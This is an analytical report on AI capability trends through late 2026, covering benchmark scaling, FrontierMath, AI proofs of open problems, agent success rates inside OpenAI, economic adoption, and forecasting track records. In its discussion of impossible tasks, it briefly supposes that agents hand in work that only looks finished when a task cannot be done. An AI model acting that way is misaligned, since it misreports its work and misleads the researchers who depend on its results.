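In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found that task scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the pattern completely.

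Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). The score depends on how likely the model thinks the right answer is compared with each of the wrong answers listed. A model might double the probability it gives the right answer, from 10% to 20%, and still switch from that answer to a wrong one whose probability rose from 5% to 30%. Loss contains little information about the probabilities of those wrong answers.

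Loss also describes only the base model, so a forecast based on it leaves out gains from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. METR calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, so even loss, the smooth part of the forecast, has become harder to extrapolate.

### FrontierMath from launch to saturation

The most dramatic jump so far has been in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 exceptionally difficult problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and it gets one point only if the answer is correct. A long derivation with one slip therefore scores zero, the same as no attempt.

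The table lists, in order of release, some of the models that Epoch AI and OpenAI tested on Tier 4 over the next 14 months. The earliest figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

| Model | Score | Approximate odds | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2% | 1 to 47 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 to 7 | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 1 to 4 | Original |
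| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 to 1.7 | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 5 to 1 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 40 to 1 | Corrected |

The largest jump in the table, from 38% to 83%, is partly an artefact of errors in the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If no model could earn a point on those 19, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers came from about 30 sound problems, and its real success rate was nearer 60%. Some of the faulty problems may have been answerable, so the true rate is probably between 38% and 60%.

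The odds also make the rest of the curve look less abrupt. They rose about 28-fold from Grok 4 to GPT-5.4 Pro and about 67-fold from there to GPT-6 Astra, though the correction inflates the second figure. The last step added less than 15 points to the score but cut wrong answers from about seven to one. The percentages showed a slow start, a leap and a slowdown, while the odds grew quickly throughout.

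An S-curve explains why growth like this looks like a jump, but not why the odds doubled almost eleven times in 14 months. Epoch AI had suggested checking whether any earlier model had solved the newly solved problems, to find out whether such a gain came from reliability or new ability. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. Even if every corrected problem had previously been impossible, GPT-6 Astra solved at least eight unaltered problems that no model had solved in any recorded run up to and including GPT-5.4 Pro's. Better reliability on previously solved problems can't account for those, although earlier models may have been able to solve some of them once in a thousand attempts.

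OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results suggest this did not give the company's models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back. By September 2026, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

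### From test questions to open problems

Epoch AI also gave GPT-5.4 Pro a set of problems that no mathematician had solved, and it solved none of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and the 32 exceeded the total for 1992 to 2025.

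There was little warning in the aggregate figures. In mid-August, METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of how much AI had sped up discovery, looked at five well-known lists of open problems and found three AI-assisted solutions that year. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, but it found no acceleration in areas such as the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish. METR suggests several possible reasons for the contrast, including how much people spend on AI in each field. Scoring may be another reason, because a chess program can get slightly stronger, while an open problem counts as open until someone completely solves it.

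The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an example of steady progress that can look like a sudden jump. It states that certain points known to lie in a vertical strip are all exactly on its centre line. Until October 2026 mathematicians could exclude the points only from a sliver at the edges. Then OpenAI published a proof that excluded them from a quarter of the strip, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On November 20 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis. A list of solved problems shows only a jump in November, but anyone tracking the width of the excluded region would have had about six weeks' notice.

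### More attempts, more agents or better methods

The number of results also depends on how many problems people give to the systems. A model that can solve 2% of open problems produces two results from 100 problems and 80 from 4,000. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and its October release covered 372 of them (9%), of which 63% were fully solved. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a 45% success rate, so the choice of problems makes a great difference. Developers had also begun to try AI on famous problems in bulk, which must explain some of the jump in djbinder's count.

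Large numbers of agents explain less of the apparent jump. OpenAI used about 10,000 of them for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in September 2026, but the typical result in the October release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis probably needed far more computing. In August, OpenAI had estimated the total cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at about $2,000, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

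A controlled test gives some idea of what extra computing adds. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Two more solutions is a useful gain, but ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much, and the model alone had already solved most of the problems.

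The results also don't look like the product of brute search. If AI systems mainly tried huge numbers of cases, we would expect them to be best at finding counterexamples, since a single case can refute a general claim. But counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results were long arguments in which every step had to be correct, and small gains in reliability help most with such arguments.

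Broad measures of capability are consistent with steady growth. The ECI rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and GPT-5 in August 2025. It rose another 16 points, to 166, with GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Neither increase resembles the jump in solved problems. Astra's score on the mathematics benchmarks alone was higher, at 170, so mathematics probably did benefit from something extra.

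New training methods are the most likely explanation for the fast growth in mathematical skill. Erdil attributes an earlier leap in mathematics scores to reasoning models, and METR suggests that models began to make discoveries once developers trained them against automatic checks as well as on human writing. But those methods were in use well before the summer of 2026, so the thresholds and the sudden increase in attempts better explain why so many solutions arrived in the same six months. Dividing the credit more exactly would be guesswork, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

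The next jump may start from a score that looks just as unpromising. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. If Astra's successors doubled their odds every quarter, they would solve about a third of the set within a year. But the two solved problems could also just be the easiest on the list, and we can't tell from the score alone which is the case.

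## How far do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Benchmark designers give an AI system complete instructions and decide in advance how to score its answer. Real work often comes with missing context and late feedback, which AI systems handle less well, so they are likely to do worse at work than on tests. The most detailed figures on the size of this gap come from OpenAI, which has studied how its own researchers use coding agents.

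### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, looked at what researchers hand over to agents and how often the agents succeed. A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), brought the figures up to date. It estimates how often agents finished a task without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups of tasks:

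| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

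Researchers delegate a lot of work to agents despite the agents' failures. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, though the question was hypothetical. An agent that fails more than half the time can be very useful if a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time and is easy to spot.

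### How OpenAI judged success

There were too many work sessions to mark by hand, so for the September report OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to sort them by outcome. The success rates covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish.

Leaving out sessions that a classifier can't classify can distort the success rate a lot. If it finds 46 successes and 54 failures but can't classify another 30 sessions, the reported rate is 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%. It may also count work as a success when the work looks right but turns out weeks later to contain a serious mistake. The task lengths are estimates too, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

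OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so some of these details may have changed, and it would be unwise to combine success rates from the two reports.

Counting only unassisted successes is a strict standard. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If an agent needs only a one-minute correction to complete six hours of work, it still saves the researcher most of a day, although it could not have replaced them.

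In the September report, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with agents failing at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone, because an agent with a supervisor can finish tasks it would otherwise get wrong.

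The biggest difficulty is interpreting the trend. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. To see how large this effect could be, suppose researchers delegate a mix of easy and hard tasks, all of which take a person three hours.

| Situation | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
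|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Same agent, easier tasks | 70% | 70% | 10% | 52% |
| Better agent, harder tasks | 10% | 85% | 25% | 31% |

In the second row, the success rate nearly doubles although the agent hasn't improved. In the third, the agent has improved by 15 points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate has risen by only 3 points because researchers now trust it with harder work.

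Researchers at OpenAI have probably learned which requests tend to work, which pushes the success rate up. But the September report found that they were also delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would pull it down. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A cleaner test would give old and new models the same sample of past requests.

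### Naam's case against the charts

Three days after OpenAI's November report, Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam worked out 80% time horizons for real tasks from OpenAI's report and from the documentation for a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, and compared them with three horizons based on benchmarks or forecasts. Two of those three convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's time horizons, and the third comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

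| Horizon used for comparison | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Implied by the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning that the benchmark trend, taken literally, has the best agents handling about three days of work with 80% reliability. Dividing by 133 and 177 gives the internal horizons. On Naam's figures, the agents are that reliable in practice only on tasks that take about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

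Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Naam takes this as a reason to doubt that AI will soon be able to do years of human work on its own.

### How much of the gap is real?

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Some gap certainly exists, but its size is much less certain, for several reasons.

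Besides using different tasks, METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR's testers were new to each task, and Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long over repairs as the regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, then a "one-hour" task at OpenAI might have taken METR's testers between 5 and 18 hours. That alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about 2-fold to 7-fold. This correction is very rough because it is based on a small number of repairs to one organisation's code, but it could be the largest single correction.

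The conversion from the ECI is also doubtful. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from the ECI's past relationship with METR's horizons, and nobody observed a model completing 27-hour tasks four times out of five. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by February, so there is little data to check the longest horizons against. Errors in the human timings are a smaller problem. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far too little to explain Naam's ratios.

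Short horizons are hard to compare for a different reason. Both of Naam's internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises over that range. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI, an agent with a 12-minute horizon is only slightly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon. The ratio would then be a poor measure of the gap, because replacing 12 minutes with 30 would cut the ratio from 133 to 53.

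In an addendum, Naam considers another objection, that one company may be ahead of the others. OpenAI's and Google's figures don't include Anthropic, which has published less detailed data. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so one can't convert that figure into a time horizon. A lead for Anthropic might explain why the ratios based on the best model anywhere are about four times as high as the ones based on matching models, but not the remaining 33-fold and 41-fold gaps.

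Naam's addendum also discusses impossible tasks. Researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that can't work or a fix for a fault that lies somewhere else. Suppose 15% of requests are like this, and an agent succeeds at 90% of the others. Its overall success rate is 76.5%, which is below the 80% mark. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80%, however short the tasks were. An 80% horizon for unfiltered work therefore depends partly on how many of the requests are possible. A good human researcher would also fail at these impossible requests, but would hopefully say that they can't be done instead of handing in something that looks finished.

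Impossible tasks may also affect how fast the horizon seems to grow. One can make a rough estimate by treating OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fitting METR's time-horizon formula to the success rates:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

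The 80% figures are shaky because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes. They also suggest why the argument about speed is hard to settle. The 80% horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over seven months, doubling about every five months. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. So at a 50% success rate, agents at OpenAI may have been improving almost as fast on real work as on benchmarks, but from a much lower starting point. A change in what researchers delegate could account for some of that growth.

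Naam's central warning still holds. A horizon of 27 hours on benchmark tasks does not mean that an agent can take over 27 hours of someone's job, and forecasters who treat the two as equal will predict large effects too early. But the specific multiples don't hold up, because plausible corrections could remove most of a 33-fold gap. The claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than benchmarks predict is plausible for unsupervised work that must be highly reliable, but doubtful for work that somebody checks.

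A large gap would also matter less if it stayed constant. If real-world horizons were 32 times shorter than benchmark horizons but doubled every five months, they would reach today's benchmark level after five doublings, or about two years. If the gap keeps widening, it could take far longer. Four to seven months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which will happen.

### Tests built from paid work

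Some evaluators try to narrow the gap between tests and real work by basing benchmarks on work that people pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's finished document, spreadsheet or presentation with one that another professional made, without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases.

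The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, tested agents on whole freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. The best agent completed 2.5% of them well enough that a client would have accepted the work.

Models have improved much since then, so neither score describes what they can do now. The comparison is still useful because both tests used real paid work from the same period, yet one score was nearly twenty times the other. GDPval's tasks were mostly self-contained and came with the relevant files, while the freelance projects were long and needed every part to be good enough. Both are real work, but an office that can divide its work into well-specified pieces may already get good results from a system that would fail at the whole project.

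*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark of eleven valuable fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Scores were also low, with the best model at 12% in November. The benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance because its designers expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a small number of sectors that can make good use of the most capable models. It therefore doesn't measure what share of ordinary office work AI can do. Designers also have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail, because they want a new benchmark to leave room for improvement. And a score of 12% can rise above 80% within a year, as FrontierMath showed.

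### From capability to effect

An agent that can do a job well has no economic effect until people use it, and people use agents much less outside AI companies than inside them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied use of Codex, OpenAI's platform for agents. They found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, but use elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

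The wider economy is further behind. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The overall share is rising gradually. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. The employee figure can be higher than the business figure because large firms employ many people and because some employees use AI even if their employer hasn't adopted it.

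Reported effects on profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, little changed from the previous survey. The companies that already saw an effect may now be seeing a bigger one, but the roughly flat share means the benefits weren't spreading to many new companies.

Evidence from the labour market is mixed. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million workers. Goldman Sachs also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so by these two counts AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed. Both counts are incomplete. The layoff count may include cuts that companies would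 have made anyway, and it misses companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. According to Goldman Sachs, AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. HRD America reported that overall unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled.

Productivity growth, which should eventually reflect any large saving of labour, hasn't risen sharply either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large".

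### Why slow effects don't prove slow capability

It is tempting to conclude that the benchmarks must be wrong and that AI can't do very much. But the effect on the economy depends on several things, and capability is only one of them. A simple way to write this is:

share of all working time saved = share of work in firms that use AI × share of their work that AI helps with × time saved on that work

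Suppose firms that use AI account for a quarter of all work, and AI saves them 30% of the time on 10% of their work. The saving is 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.75% of all working time. If that saving built up over three years, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth each year, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If a much better model saved 60% of the time on the same tasks, the total saving would still be only 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large gain in capability can be nearly invisible in national statistics while few firms use AI and those firms use it for only a small part of their work.

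Adopting AI also takes time, because a firm has to choose a system, connect it to its records, work out who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff. A survey of profits in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects many decisions that managers made in 2025 about much weaker models.

Speeding up one part of a project can also leave work waiting at another. OpenAI's September report makes this point about the company's own research, where the tasks agents can't do will take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck. If agents do 80% of a project instantly and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the project goes at most five times as fast. Checking can easily be part of that 20%, because even correctable errors have to be found. The Rundown AI gives an example from mathematical results OpenAI released in October. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because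 of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Weak economic effects are still some evidence about capability. If agents could already do most office jobs cheaply and without supervision, firms would have a strong reason to adopt them quickly, and the delay would be harder to explain. The late-2026 figures are therefore evidence against that level of capability. They offer little evidence about whether agents can do a third or two thirds of a given profession's tasks with supervision, because slow adoption could keep the economic effects weak in either case.

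Inside OpenAI, by contrast, adoption is nearly complete. Researchers use agents all day and say they would give up a large part of their teams to keep them, yet without help the agents still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, so they are better evidence of the limits of capability than the employment figures are.

Anyone who plans around the economic data could see effects grow quickly even in a year when capabilities did not improve. In the example above, raising the share of work in firms that use AI from a quarter to three quarters would triple the time saved with no change in the models.

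## How accurate have short-range forecasts been?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022. The actual best score was 50%, a result they had considered very unlikely.

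A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. It brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. But they were too optimistic about carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

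### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped to compare their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
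| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, short computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, this is a good record. The FrontierMath forecast looks extremely accurate, but OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% soon after the survey opened, which gave later respondents a large hint. On SWE-bench, some people's forecasts were too high because they expected scores to rise quickly once they reached the steep part of the S-curve, as happens on many benchmarks.

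The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because its starting figure used an old number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would have raised that to about $22 billion. The starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the gap, and the rest comes from revenue growing faster than forecasters expected.

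Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the survey. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue. Someone looking only at benchmark forecasts for 2025 would have had little reason to expect that people would soon underestimate AI badly.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scorecard

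Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored some of its forecasts and his own. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) concludes that all three groups underestimated progress, but AI experts did so less than superforecasters and the public.

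| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, from August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median expert, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
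| Most forecasters | Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 made very high scores easier to reach, which explains part of the error. But models had already scored 40% on the original version by the end of 2025, so the forecast was too low even without the corrections.

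The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test, a level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, possibly because the test's problems change over time. Experts were too cautious by either figure, but a gain of four problems is too small to show that they were wrong by five years.

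The time-horizon forecast failed for a different reason, which is that panelists misjudged current capabilities at least as much as future progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, when the longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, presumably because Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic had been using it internally since February. Panelists said AI would take until December to reach about three hours, but a model that could do it already existed and nobody had published the measurement.

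Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also read benchmark scores on an ordinary scale, where going from 2% to 4% looks like a tiny gain. His later forecasts did better. For example, he predicted an 80% horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

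### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year. The longest 50% time horizon at that point was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two doublings would give about 19 hours. Because recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend, she raised her median for the end of the year to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

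Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, saying it was much too low. She explained that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

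None of this showed that AI had already passed 24 hours. Her argument was that ten months of the year remained. One can check it by extending the February estimate to December at two different speeds:

| Horizon in February | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 14 hours | 30 hours |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 32 hours | 68 hours |

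The 24-hour figure would be too high only if the true February horizon were near the bottom of the interval and progress also fell back to the old pace. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it, and nobody has done so directly. The benchmark extrapolation that Naam criticised would imply a 50% horizon above 100 hours in September, but its reliability is doubtful.

The gap between 24 and 100 hours is only about two doublings. At four months per doubling, Cotra's January forecast was off by about eight months.

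Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would still mean much at that length, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last, but they can share a month-long project, and projects that take years almost always consist of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a "manager" agent might divide a project of any size among them. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months. But if it worked for many projects, forecasts of "200 hours" and "2,000 hours" would no longer describe very different abilities.

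Her other January forecasts were more accurate. She predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, only slightly ahead of schedule. She also gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks during 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected five successes in total by December.

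In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked the list. AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the mathematical olympiad, and they could probably make a simple visual novel (a text-based game). Cotra had given AI only a 20% chance of writing a publishable paper in a top mathematics or computer science journal. She considered that forecast beaten "in spirit" because AI had proved new results, although it still explained them badly. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

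That makes four successes on a generous count. If the five Cotra expected had been spread evenly over the year, about three would have arrived by mid-August. She estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. There were only ten tasks, and several were hard to judge, so the figure could easily have been quite different.

### The mathematics forecast

The largest error in these records is about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, roughly 28 years before that date.

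Some of the error may come from how people answer questions about distant dates. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that wording alone can move researchers' dates for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years. Even a shift that large would have left the mathematics forecast more than a decade late.

People who followed AI closely also failed to predict the advance. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

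### AI 2027 and the leaders of AI companies

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes events month by month, so readers can compare its dates with what happened. If a result it predicts for 12 months after publication takes 16 months, progress has moved at 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, of the scenario's pace.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also grades its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August the group put the figure at 70% to 90%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation in between, including mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. The estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, counting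 every prediction separately gave 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group preferred to average within each category first.

In the February grading, the result for time horizons was especially sensitive to the choice of baseline, because the graph originally published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the model had actually predicted.

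The scenario has also had clear misses. It had China merging its main AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this. It also predicted much more public concern about AI than surveys have shown. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. For short-range planning, a pace of 70% to 90% of the scenario's is quite close, since something predicted within six months would have taken about seven to nine.

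Company leaders' forecasts were too early by a wider margin. Todd's rule is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18. The best-known case is from March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this probably wasn't true even inside Anthropic.

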